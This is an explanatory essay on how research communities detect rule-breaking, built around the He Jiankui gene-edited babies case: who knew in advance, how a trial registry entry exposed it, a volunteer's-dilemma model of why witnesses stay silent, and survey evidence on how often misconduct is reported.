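# Registries and Reporting Channels for Detecting Rule-Breaking Researchers

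## How a research community can learn that a member is breaking its rules

Scientists work under rules from many sources. Legislatures pass statutes, funders attach conditions to their grants, universities and hospitals require an ethics committee's approval before anyone experiments on people, and professional bodies publish codes of conduct. Few of these institutions watch the work itself. Most of the people who know what happens in a laboratory work there, and everyone else depends on them for information. Detection here means getting news of a violation from the few people who know about it to someone who can act on it.

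In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. About sixty people outside his project had known or suspected what he was doing, but no report stopped him. The usual remedies for such a failure are public registries in which researchers describe a study before starting it, confidential reporting channels, legal protection for people who use them, checks by journals, and penalties.

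### Heritable genome editing and the cost of finding out late

Genome editing lets scientists add, remove or rewrite particular stretches of DNA in a living cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts DNA at a chosen place. *Human genome editing*, an overview by the World Health Organization (WHO), separates the uses by the kind of cell and what happens to it afterwards. Doctors have already edited somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, to treat sickle-cell disease and other conditions, and the patient's children don't inherit those changes. Researchers also edit embryos, eggs and sperm in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that someone then uses to start a pregnancy, so descendants can inherit the change. Many writers call this germline editing, although WHO also uses "germline" for the laboratory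 work.

Editing an embryo's DNA creates risks for people who do not yet exist. An expert committee described these risks in WHO's *Human genome editing* (2021), a framework for governments. The edit may reach only some of the embryo's cells (mosaicism), alter DNA elsewhere, or make an unwanted change at the intended place. The committee wanted scientists to understand these harms fully before anyone considered the procedure as medicine. It also noted that couples at risk of passing on a disease often have safer and cheaper options, such as testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one.

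How useful it is to detect heritable editing depends on when it is detected. An authority that learns of the plan before a doctor transfers the edited embryo to the uterus can forbid the transfer. Once a pregnancy has begun, only a termination would prevent the birth, and no regulator can properly order one. After the birth, nobody can reverse the child's edit, though doctors can still follow the child's health, a court can punish the people responsible, and officials can block a second attempt. By contrast, a journal can retract a paper based on invented data, and other scientists can stop relying on it, even if it has already done some harm. A detection system that works tolerably well for fraud may therefore be nearly useless against heritable editing.

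### Four kinds of breach

Whether anyone can act on a report depends on what kind of rule the researcher broke. It may be a law, a condition of approval or funding, a standard of research integrity, or a professional norm with no legal force.

Even when a rule is set by law, it is often hard to say which law applies. Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act forbids anyone knowingly to alter a human cell or embryo in a way that descendants could inherit, and 29 countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty with a similar ban. More commonly, the WHO committee found, legislators had written their laws for a neighbouring field such as fertility treatment or clinical trials, and it was unclear or accidental that they applied to genome editing. In China, for example, a 2003 ministerial order told fertility doctors not to use techniques that would seriously harm future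 generations, yet after He's announcement in 2018 some observers still blamed a regulatory vacuum. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He and two others of practising medicine without a licence. China has since made heritable editing an offence in its own right, but someone who wanted to report the experiment while it was under way could not have cited such an offence.

Conditions of approval and funding bind a researcher through an institution. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), an American university that wants federal money for research on people must promise in writing to follow the rules and, for most such studies, certify that an ethics committee has approved the work before it begins. Breaking the promise need not be a crime. Instead, the committee withdraws its approval or the funder withdraws its money, though a researcher with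 private money may have no federal funding to lose. This kind of rule can also have the same effect as a law. As of 2021, Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money to review a proposed trial of heritable editing. Nobody may run such a trial without the agency's permission, so the budget clause in effect prohibited these trials for as long as Congress kept it.

Research integrity concerns the truthfulness of the scientific record, and the American definition of research misconduct is much narrower than most people expect. Federal rules define it as "fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism" in proposing, conducting or reviewing research, or in reporting results. In *What is ORI's mission?*, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees research funded by the US Public Health Service, explains the three terms. Fabrication is making up data or results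 and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without credit. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, a finding also requires a significant departure from accepted practice, an intentional, knowing or reckless act, and proof that the charge is more likely true than not.

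Suppose a doctor edits embryos without approval, starts a pregnancy, and publishes an accurate account. However serious the act, it is not research misconduct under the federal definition, because the doctor did not fabricate data, falsify records, or plagiarize.

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) drew the same line in *Assessing Research Misconduct Allegations Involving Clinical Research*, guidance that was on its website in 2020. Failing to obtain a participant's consent, departing from the approved plan, or changing the plan without permission would not be misconduct unless somebody had also falsified or fabricated the research record. ORI would pass such complaints to the FDA or to the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal body responsible for participants' safety. ORI's current page omits that list, but the regulation still leaves the ethical treatment of human subjects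 to other rules. Lying to hide an unapproved experiment might count as misconduct, depending on where the researcher lied. ORI treated a false report to a trial's data centre about who had examined the patients as falsification, but it left forging a physician's signature on medical orders to other agencies.

The federal definition of research misconduct used to be wider. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Handbook for Institutional Research Integrity Officers* reproduces an older federal text that included "other practices that seriously deviate" from what scientists commonly accept in proposing, conducting or reporting research. An unapproved experiment on embryos would easily fit those words. The government dropped them in its 2005 revision, as the office's *Question and Answers* records, and did not restore them in the latest revision, *Public Health Service Policies on Research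 Misconduct* (2024), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has applied since January 2026. Universities can still hold their staff to broader standards, and the office accepts in *ORI Responses to Issues Arising from Inquiries and Investigations* that an institution may punish conduct outside the federal definition. The office also disclaims any jurisdiction over research for which nobody sought or received Public Health Service money.

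Professional norms cover the most researchers but have the weakest enforcement. In July 2019 the Director-General of WHO declared that it would be "irresponsible at this time" for anyone to proceed with clinical uses of germline editing. The statement applies to scientists in every country but carries no penalty. Similarly, the World Medical Association (1964), which adopted the Declaration of Helsinki as a statement of research ethics for physicians, holds that everyone involved in medical research should uphold the declaration's principles, but it cannot compel them to. Norms are sometimes enforced indirectly. A court deciding whether a doctor was negligent may consider the guidelines of professional societies, as the WHO committee noted, and an insurer may refuse to cover a doctor who ignores them. But these effects depend on a patient bringing a case or an insurer asking questions, and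 they don't give a worried colleague anyone to contact.

### What an ethics committee can see

The ethics committee has the best chance of stopping an unethical study early, because it must approve research on human participants before it starts. Americans call this committee an institutional review board. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest may answer questions about a project but may not take part in reviewing it.

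Committee members read the proposal and the consent form. They ask whether the design minimizes risks, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained, whether the selection of participants is fair, and whether consent will be informed. They can approve the study, demand changes or refuse. University officials may block a study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. American committees should not weigh the long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces, such as its effects on public policy, so much of the argument about what heritable genome editing would do to society is outside their review.

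The committee's powers continue after it approves a study. It reviews riskier studies at least once a year, normally until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. Investigators must get its agreement before changing the plan, except to remove an immediate danger to a participant. The committee can send an observer to watch the research or the consent interviews, and it can require someone other than the investigators to confirm that nothing important has changed. It can suspend or end its approval when researchers ignore its requirements or when participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

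The committee is a strong check on researchers who are willing to ask permission, but its oversight starts from a file that the researchers themselves open and fill with proposals, sample consent forms and progress reports. If a researcher never applies, the committee has no study to review each year and nowhere to send an observer. A researcher who submits a harmless plan and carries out a different one is somewhat more likely to be caught, because a visit might reveal the difference, but someone needs a reason to visit.

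### How news of a breach gets out

Detection prevents harm only if someone learns of the breach, the information reaches a body with authority over it, and that body acts before the harm occurs. If each step succeeded four times in five (an invented and generous figure), the whole sequence would succeed only about half the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly 0.51. The information can come from the researcher's own declaration, a person who knows about the work, review at publication, or outsiders such as journalists.

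A declaration in advance makes all three steps easy. In 2019 the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he planned to follow He Jiankui and edit embryos to resist HIV, but for couples in which the woman carried the virus. When he found no willing participants, he named dwarfism, deafness and blindness as other possible targets. That October the Russian health ministry cited a 2012 decree regulating the use of embryos, called heritable editing premature and said it would not approve his plans. The WHO committee's account of the episode shows an authority acting in time on public information. It is weaker evidence that declarations stop determined people, since Rebrikov had trouble recruiting anyway and evidently did not mind his plans being public. Ethics applications and trial registration require scientists to declare their plans, but a scientist who expects a refusal has an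 obvious motive to skip both.

Colleagues, students, nurses and technicians often learn of a breach first. In one case collected by the Office of Research Integrity, someone saw a postdoctoral fellow adding liquid to labelled vials before an experiment. The observer secretly checked the vials, found that the fellow had spiked them with radioactive material, and told the laboratory director. The director then gave the fellow deliberately mislabelled animals, and the fellow obtained the results expected from the false labels. The university found misconduct and retracted four papers.

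Students in another case tried a similar trap on their professor, passing off control samples as real ones. He reported results that those samples could not have produced. But the students had not told a chairman, dean or lawyer beforehand, so they had no witness whom the authorities could trust and could not prove what the samples had contained. ORI had to rely on other evidence.

People also need somewhere to report rule-breaking. The WHO committee urged governments that prohibit heritable editing to consider how they would identify violations and whether individuals and institutions had a way to report them. It also asked what would happen if the researcher moved the work to a country with little or no oversight. Even an office that receives a complaint may not pursue it. When ORI finds that no Public Health Service money is involved, it closes the case and at most refers it to another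 agency.

Editors and referees get involved later, once the results have been written up. This can be early enough to prevent much of the harm from fabricated data, which comes from other people believing the paper. But if the research involved an experiment on a person, the harm may already be done. Editors and referees can then deny the researcher credit and alert the authorities, which may discourage the next attempt.

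Journalists, patient groups and scientists elsewhere can follow up a rumour, a conference talk or an odd entry in a public database. They owe the researcher's institution no loyalty, which makes them useful where insiders are afraid or complicit. But they have no power to inspect a clinic or halt a procedure, so they must rely on publicity to get some other body to act. A careful reporter needs confirmation before publishing, which leaves that body less time to act.

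Having several ways to detect rule-breaking helps less than it appears to, because the same secrecy can defeat more than one of them. A researcher who avoids the ethics committee also has reason to avoid the registries, choose collaborators who will keep quiet, and hold back the manuscript until the experiment is over. Until then, a warning is most likely to come from someone who already knows about the experiment.

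## What outsiders knew about the gene-edited babies before the news broke

Dozens of people could have warned about He Jiankui's experiment. Ryan Ferrell, a publicist He hired, later catalogued about sixty outsiders who had known or suspected. Ferrell called them He's "circle of trust", a phrase that *Science* borrowed for its investigation, *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*. They included senior scientists in China and the United States, business executives, a fertility doctor in New York and at least one Chinese politician.

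The count deserves some caution because Ferrell later did part-time work for He's wife, and a long list makes He look less like a lone rogue. The count also combines people who heard of the plan in 2016 with people who learned of it only after a pregnancy had begun.

### The experiment by date

He Jiankui had trained in the United States, as a doctoral student of Michael Deem at Rice University and then in the laboratory of Stephen Quake, a bioengineer at Stanford. By 2016 he was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen and ran a DNA-sequencing company, Direct Genomics. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells, in embryos from couples in which only the man had the virus. Washing the man's sperm before fertilization already keeps him from infecting the child, so the edit could only help against an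 infection later in life. Provincial investigators concluded that He began assembling a secret project team in June 2016, according to *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), an article on the ethics of the case.

On 7 March 2017, He Jiankui applied to the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital for ethics approval. The approval reassured several outsiders. It carried seven signatures, including that of the committee's chair, a former director of Direct Genomics. After the scandal, the hospital said that it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met to discuss the study. The provincial investigators also accused He of forging the review papers but published no proof.

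On 10 June 2017 two couples came to SUSTech to discuss taking part. He Jiankui and a postdoctoral researcher went through the consent forms with them while a lab member filmed. Two visitors sat across the table. One was Deem, and the other was Yu Jun, a co-founder of the sequencing company Beijing Genomics Institute and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both couples agreed to join, and six more followed. Yu told Science that he and Deem had been chatting about something else and that he did not know He Jiankui planned to implant edited embryos.

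A first transfer of an edited embryo failed. In early April 2018, He Jiankui emailed several people that a woman was pregnant ten days after a transfer, so the successful transfer took place in late March. Only people who learned of the plan before then had a chance to prevent the twins' birth, since anyone who learned of it later could at best have prevented the next pregnancy.

The twins were born in October, quite prematurely, according to emails that Quake gave The New York Times for *Gene-Edited Babies*. He Jiankui publicly gave the date as early November. On 8 November, He submitted the study to China's clinical trial registry. MIT Technology Review broke the story on 25 November (the morning of 26 November in China), and He confirmed the births within hours. Two days later, at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong, He revealed that a second woman was in the early stages of pregnancy.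 On 29 November, the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work.

### What six of the confidants heard, said and did

Stephen Quake learned of the plan early and stayed in touch with He Jiankui longest. When He visited Stanford in August 2016 and said he wanted to create the first gene-edited babies, Quake called it a terrible idea. He Jiankui persisted, so Quake told him that if he went ahead he should get ethics approval, obtain proper consent and edit only for a serious medical need. Soon afterwards, He Jiankui wrote to Quake, promising to get local approval before "the first genetic edited human baby" and asking him to keep the matter confidential. In June 2017, He Jiankui sent Quake a document showing the hospital's approval.

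In April 2018, He Jiankui emailed Quake about the pregnancy under the subject line "Success!", and Quake answered, "Wow, that's quite an achievement! Hopefully she will carry to term". Quake also forwarded the news to a senior gene-editing expert, who replied that he had assumed it had already happened. In October, after the births, Quake texted another prominent scientist, who was also unsurprised. Neither scientist raised the alarm. Quake then advised He to submit the work to a journal and to brief experts privately before going public.

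Quake told the New York Times that he had not expected He Jiankui to go through with it and had assumed that a refusal from an ethics committee would end the matter. Once he saw an approval, he considered the hospital responsible. Quake said he would have been "very aggressive about telling people" had he seen any hint of misconduct. Yet he had worried for years that He was the sort to cut corners, and the emails from 2017 and 2018 contain no request to stop.

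By October 2018 Quake arguably had such a hint. He Jiankui admitted at their meeting that two hospitals were involved but only one had approved the study. Quake told him to straighten that out. When He reported that the second hospital had signed to acknowledge the first one's approval, Quake replied that this was great news.

Craig Mello of the University of Massachusetts, who won a Nobel Prize in 2006 for genetics research, objected far more bluntly. Mello joined Direct Genomics' scientific advisory board in October 2017. A month later, during a break in a company meeting, He Jiankui asked him about using CRISPR to keep parents from passing HIV to their children. Mello says the conversation was hypothetical, but emails the Associated Press obtained through a public records request show him introducing He to a colleague for advice on "a therapy he is contemplating". After learning of the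 pregnancy, Mello wrote that He was risking the child's health and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello remained an adviser for eight more months, attended a company meeting in China a week before the summit, and resigned on 6 December. In his statements, Mello repeated his disapproval but did not explain why he had told no authority.

William Hurlbut, a physician and bioethicist at Stanford, treated He as a young man in need of guidance. Hurlbut and Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, included him in a small meeting on the ethics of the technology in early 2017, where he said that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". He visited Hurlbut again that June, five days before the consent meeting, and did not mention that the study was under way. Hurlbut spent many hours with him over the following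 year and admonished him more than once, hoping that a relationship "might preempt foolish behavior". By the autumn of 2018 Hurlbut suspected that He had implanted an embryo, as he told the Associated Press in *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018).

Bill Efcavitch, another adviser to Direct Genomics, was an early confidant. Efcavitch doubted that any pregnancy would be viable and asked He why he would take such a risk with his career. After the April email, Efcavitch secretly hoped that the attempt would fail, because he expected the world to demonize He. Mark DeWitt, a biophysicist at Berkeley, says he tried to dissuade He, though the Associated Press gives no date for this. A draft paper about the twins thanked DeWitt for editing it. DeWitt disputes that and says he saw the paper but gave only general feedback.

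Michael Deem, by contrast, may not have been an outsider at all. He told the Associated Press in 2018 that he had been present when some participants gave their consent, and he defended the project's preparatory work on animals. His lawyers later denied, in a statement reported by Science, that he had met the twins' parents or any other couple with edited embryos. Both statements could be true if neither couple at the June 2017 meeting went on to have embryos edited, but outsiders cannot check this because the participants' identities are confidential. The news site STAT has since reported that Deem was the final author on He's manuscript about the trial and regularly received data from it, including DNA sequences from the children's cells. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* records both of STAT's claims and Deem's denial, through his lawyers, that he received the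 data.

Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped write a national report on genome editing, may have had the best chance to stop the twins' birth. He Jiankui met him before the successful embryo transfer, in January 2018 according to Science or in February according to the Associated Press, and told him that an ethics committee had approved a study to edit embryos for reproduction. Porteus spent at least half an hour telling He why it was wrong, urged him to talk to senior colleagues in China, and assumed that he had dissuaded him. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus said later.

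He Jiankui also tended to stop updating people who objected. Porteus heard nothing more after that meeting. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, said the idea was nuts when He told him about it before the pregnancies began, and heard nothing more from him. By the time there was a pregnancy, the people most likely to report it therefore knew the least.

### How the registry entry exposed the trial

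He Jiankui's experiment came to light because he wanted to publish it. *Nature* requires researchers to register a human trial before they submit a paper about it, and He had neglected to do so. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), he posted a description of the trial, its ethics approval and genetic data in the Chinese registry on 8 November 2018. The entry gave the study's start date as 7 March 2017. He had registered the trial retrospectively, seventeen months after the first consent meeting and several weeks after the births.

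The registry did not accept the study. Caixin's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* reported that the registry told He the same day, 8 November, that the trial did not meet its requirements, and that by 28 November he had still not answered the registry's questions about ethics review, consent, design and funding. The documents were still open to anyone who searched for them.

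Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, heard rumours while in China, then searched for the documents and found them, according to *CRISPR babies* (Lovell-Badge, 2019), a first-hand account by one of the summit's organizers. The documents described a plan to edit embryos and transfer them to the uterus. The attached data included genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks, so at least one pregnancy was far along. Regalado could not tell whether anyone had given birth, and He Jiankui declined to comment by telephone. Regalado asked another gene-editing scientist, Fyodor Urnov, to read the documents, and Urnov confirmed that the effort aimed to produce a human with altered genes (article reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram*, 2019). The story appeared seventeen days after He Jiankui posted the registry entry.

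The Associated Press learned of the experiment separately. According to Easton, a source told its chief medical reporter that a Chinese researcher had implanted edited embryos, and its journalists worked on the story for about three weeks. They persuaded He to share his data and showed his manuscript in confidence to at least three senior American researchers, who also kept quiet. Ferrell had planned a coordinated announcement a month or two after the summit and did not know that his client had posted the trial online.

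Without the registry, the news would probably still have come out, but on He Jiankui's schedule. The twins had already been born by the time it did come out, so it was too late to protect them.

### Whom they could have told

All six men could in principle have written to SUSTech or to China's National Health Commission. The table shows how early each could have known that He Jiankui meant to start a pregnancy, and lists a possible recipient that would have been easier to reach.

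| Person | Could he have known that a pregnancy was planned? | A recipient closer to hand |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake | Yes, from August 2016 | The hospital named in the approval he received |
| William Hurlbut | Yes, as an ambition, before the transfer; he suspected an actual transfer only in autumn 2018 | The summit's organizers, through Doudna |
| Bill Efcavitch | Yes, from early on, though the date is unclear | Direct Genomics' other advisers |
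| Craig Mello | Perhaps from November 2017; he knew of an actual pregnancy in April 2018 | His own university |
| Mark DeWitt | Probably, since he tried to dissuade He; the date is unclear | The journals to which He planned to send the draft |
| Michael Deem | Disputed; he attended a consent meeting in June 2017 | Rice University |

Most of these recipients had little power. Rice was a serious option in Deem's case because it could investigate its own professor, but Stanford and the University of Massachusetts had no authority over a scientist in Shenzhen. Direct Genomics was He's own company and did not run the experiment. The summit's organizers invited He to speak after they heard rumours about a month before the meeting, including one of local ethics approval. The summary he sent them did not mention implanted embryos.

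Chinese bodies had the power to act. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences' *Gene-edited babies* (2018) lists four sets of Chinese rules that He Jiankui had violated, two of them from 2003. But an American confidant might not have known these rules, and the 2003 principle against implanting genetically modified embryos was not binding. It's also uncertain how local officials would have responded. He once texted that he had discussed the timing of his announcement with a "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to him identified to *Science* as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. Xie did not answer the journal's questions. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, believes that the Chinese government knew all along, but he infers this from its surveillance powers and offers no direct evidence.

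The argument that confidants didn't know where to turn is weaker for those in China. Yu Jun belonged to the country's leading scientific academy. Two unnamed sources told Science that He Jiankui had also informed Pei Duanqing, a senior Chinese stem cell scientist and co-organizer of the summit, a few months before it took place. They said Pei strongly criticized the work. Pei declined to discuss the matter.

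Anyone who had seen or heard of the ethics approval could also have asked the hospital whether it was genuine, without accusing anyone. A single email might have revealed the fraud in 2017 if the signatures were forged, but if the chair had knowingly signed for his former business associate, he might have confirmed the approval. Quake and Porteus both knew of the approval before the transfer, and neither has described checking it.

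### Moral failure or no one to tell

Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, said the confidants had an ethical but not a legal responsibility to speak. Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, saw "multiple lost opportunities" and a culture of silence. An opinion piece excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project singled out Mello and argued that science must stop accepting silence.

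Chen and colleagues make the most careful case for blame. They first consider the duty of easy rescue, the principle that a person should prevent serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but reject it here because informing on a colleague can damage a scientist's reputation and end collaborations. Instead, they base the duty to report on professional codes, which ask scientists to report suspected wrongdoing even when this requires some personal sacrifice. They then argue that the confidants were partly complicit, using an account of complicity from the philosophers Chiara Lepore and Robert Goodin. In this account, doing nothing counts as contributing to a wrong when a person had a duty to act and acting would have prevented it, as when a lifeguard watches a child drown. They add that complicity comes in degrees and that most of the confidants had only a small share.

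Chen and colleagues think speaking up would almost certainly have worked, because the experiment closed as soon as the news became public. That is better evidence for going to the press than for writing privately to a hospital or ministry. The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily at first celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough and deleted the article only after the worldwide condemnation. A confidant who went to the press before late March 2018 might well have stopped the embryo transfer, but would have had to break a confidence over a plan that several confidants doubted He Jiankui would carry out.

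The opposing view is that the confidants had nobody to report to. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin and one of the summit's leaders, said it was unclear how anyone would have raised concerns. She also thought that scientists were not necessarily complicit if they steered He towards proper procedures in the hope that institutions would intervene. Quake made the same complaint more sourly, referring to "the mythical science police". *Governing with public engagement* quotes David Baltimore, the biologist who chaired the summit, as saying "we had no authority to stop him".

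Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) argue in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* that scientists' responsibilities favoured revealing the experiment, and also that it was unclear whom to approach. These views are compatible. The lack of an obvious recipient excuses a confidant who was unsure where to send a report, but it is a weaker excuse for Quake, who had nineteen months between his first conversation with He and the successful embryo transfer, and who by his own account relied on an approval that others were supposed to have checked.

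A warning after April 2018 would have come too late to prevent the twins' conception, but it might still have prevented the second woman's pregnancy. Her pregnancy was at an early stage in late November, so her embryo transfer almost certainly took place months after Quake, Mello and Efcavitch had read that the first transfer had succeeded.

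## Why people who know of a violation often do not report it

A secret shared with roughly sixty people, as He Jiankui's was, may not come out any sooner than one shared with two. Each extra witness improves the chance of a report if everyone behaves as they would alone, but extra witnesses may add nothing if each knows about the others and expects one of them to speak.

### The volunteer's dilemma

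In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Diekmann (1985) described a game in which any member of a group can make a sacrifice that benefits everyone. One sacrifice is enough, but everyone loses if they all wait for someone else. Diekmann linked that outcome to diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists Darley and Latané used in 1968 to explain why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Diekmann (1993) listed punishing someone who has violated a norm among the situations that fit the game.

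Suppose that N people know of a breach and each decides alone whether to report it. A person who reports loses c. If at least one person reports, everyone gains b, which is larger than c; otherwise nobody gains anything. A person therefore does better by reporting only if they expect nobody else to. Reporting then gives them b − c instead of zero, but if someone else reports, they get the full b by keeping quiet.

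The group could settle on one member to report while the rest rely on that person, but this takes some agreement about who it will be. Without one, the only equilibrium in which everybody behaves alike is a random one, where each person stays silent with the same probability, q. For nobody to want to change course, reporting and silence must pay equally well. Reporting pays b − c for certain. Silence pays b only if at least one of the other N − 1 people reports, which happens with probability 1 − q^(N−1). Therefore:

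b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q^(N−1) = c/b, and q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all N people stay silent is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If the burden of reporting is half the benefit (c/b = 0.5), two people who know of a violation will both stay silent about 25% of the time. With sixty people, the chance that all stay silent rises to about 49%, because each reports with a probability of only 1.2%. If each person instead has a fixed, independent 5% chance of reporting, the probability of at least one report from sixty people is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

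| People who know | Chance that each reports, in the game | Chance that nobody reports, in the game | Chance that nobody reports, if each has a fixed 5% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 60% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 49% | 5% |

*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that the chance of nobody acting rises with the size of the group even when people volunteer anonymously and only one volunteer is chosen to act, leaving the others with no burden. Reducing the burden of reporting works better. In a large group, the chance that nobody reports is close to c/b, the burden of reporting divided by its benefit. If that ratio were a tenth instead of a half, sixty people would all stay silent only about 10% of the time.

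### Where the model fits badly

The benefit b is what the person reporting gains, which may be much less than society gains. A scientist in California would get little from preventing a birth in Shenzhen except knowing they had done right. If that is worth less to the scientist than the burden of reporting, c, then c exceeds b and nobody reports, however large the group is.

Everyone in the game also knows that the breach is real and that one report will stop it. Someone who thinks the breach is only 50% likely to be real expects half the benefit but may still face the full downside of reporting. When c/b is 0.5, that doubt alone removes any advantage in reporting. Being 70% sure of the breach and 70% sure that the authorities would act has about the same effect, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

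People who know of a violation also differ, and one person with little to lose by reporting, or with a strong conscience, can be enough to get it reported. But the 95% in the fixed-chance calculation holds only if the sixty people decide independently, and they may all share the same mistaken belief. Suppose that half the time everyone believes an ethics committee has approved the work and nobody reports it, and the other half each person has a 10% chance of reporting. The average is still 5% per person, but the chance of at least one report falls from 95% to about 50%. This may be closer to He's case, since the apparent hospital approval reassured several of his confidants.

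People who know of a violation can also wait to see whether someone else reports it. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyses a version of the dilemma in which players see what the others do and choose how long to wait, while delay leaves them worse off. A report may eventually come, but for heritable editing it could easily come after the embryo transfer.

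Three people who sign a complaint together may each run less risk than one who signs alone. If the risk to each person falls steeply enough as more people join, a larger group can be more likely to report. But He Jiankui's confidants mostly heard from him separately and in confidence, so they had little chance to organize. Those who did not know about the others could hardly have been relying on them to report, so their silence needs another explanation.

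### How often witnesses report

The best-known survey is one that the polling company Gallup ran for the US Office of Research Integrity. Titus, Wells and Rhoades published the main results in *Nature* in 2008, and *Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research* (Wells, 2006) gives the details. In autumn 2005 Gallup wrote to 4,298 scientists who led projects funded by the National Institutes of Health, one per department so that no two would describe the same incident. It asked how many times in the past three academic years they had observed, or had other direct evidence of, researchers in their department allegedly fabricating, falsifying or plagiarizing. About 51% gave usable answers.

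After reviewers removed incidents that did not fit the federal definition, 201 remained, described by 164 scientists (7.4%). Of these incidents, 58% had been reported to the institution and 37% had not. The respondents themselves had reported only 24%. The 58% may be too high, because some respondents knew of an incident only because their institution was already investigating it. The reviewers also discarded nine incidents that concerned ethics committees or the treatment of human participants, so the figures provide little evidence about breaches like He's.

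Nearly all of Gallup's respondents held senior posts. *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (Horbach, Breit and colleagues, 2020) also covers junior researchers, using a 2017 survey of eight European universities. Respondents were asked whether they had "known about or justifiably suspected" various acts by faculty colleagues in the past year (PRINTEGER, *A multinational survey on research misconduct and integrity*, 2018). They were also asked to describe a case, what they did and whether anyone reported it. Professors had reported 67% of the cases they described, associate professors 37%, postdoctoral researchers 35%, and doctoral students and teaching assistants 39%. People with permanent contracts had reported 59%, and people with temporary ones 31%. Reporting rates hardly differed between men and women.

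These percentages are based on few answers. Only 1,126 of the 20,815 academic staff took part, about 5%, and 194 described a case. The authors do not claim that the proportions hold for universities generally. Still, the gap between permanent and temporary staff is large and fits the reasons respondents gave.

Many witnesses who don't file a report do something else. *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* analyzes accounts from the European survey and counts 124 cases in which the witness took some action and 24 in which the witness took none. Only 30 of the 124 ended in success, and 25 of those involved a report. Earlier surveys compiled in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* show a similar preference for informal steps. In one, covering 33 cases, more than half of the witnesses confronted the person and 12% told the ethics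 committee. Several of He's confidants similarly argued with him in private.

Surveys that ask people what they believe make reporting look far more common. In *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey of 244 people in Ethiopia, 93% agreed that investigators should report misconduct. *Scientific dishonesty* found that most Norwegian doctoral students said they would report even a supervisor, but notes that whether they actually would is unknown. *Assessing research misconduct in Iran* instead asked medical faculty what a typical research coordinator would do on learning that a principal investigator had broken the rules, and 73% expected the coordinator not to report it. Recent research has not closed this gap, since the 229 surveys and interview studies from 2016 to 2025 that Nazarovets (2026) reviewed in *Scientific misconduct, questionable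 research practices, and research climate* are largely about how researchers perceive misconduct and the climate they work in.

The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, the largest of the recent surveys, covered researchers' own conduct over three years and did not measure reporting. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) describe the results in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. They sent 63,778 emails and received 6,813 complete answers. The response rate was 21% at the eight institutions that supported the survey, the only ones for which they could calculate a reliable rate. For the most sensitive questions, they used a technique that mixes chance into the answers, so that nobody can tell from a "yes" what a particular person did. About one respondent in twelve had fabricated or falsified research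 at least once.

At that rate, a department of 24 researchers would contain two such people, yet only 7.4% of Gallup's scientists had noticed any incident in their own department over the same length of time. The comparison is rough because the countries, dates and samples differ, but it suggests that colleagues do not notice most fabrication and so never have to decide whether to report it.

### The reasons for silence

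Uncertainty about whether something is wrong keeps many people quiet. Respondents to the European survey said that 11 of 13 cases of fabrication had been reported, but only 16 of 49 authorship disputes. One doctoral student did not report a colleague who kept reanalysing data until a significant result appeared, because the practice was "not actually forbidden". *Barriers to Investigating and Reporting Research Misconduct* (2024), which the UK Research Integrity Office wrote after a public consultation, proposes universal definitions. These would help with borderline cases, but would not have helped anyone who believed that He's approval was genuine.

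Witnesses who stay silent out of loyalty are often protecting people other than the offender. One European researcher kept quiet partly because a doctoral student with little time left needed the study for a dissertation. In another case a professor told a student not to go to the ethics officer, because the group wanted to fix the problem itself. These witnesses had reason for concern. *Whistleblowing in Science* notes that a report can also damage the careers of people who merely worked with the offender.

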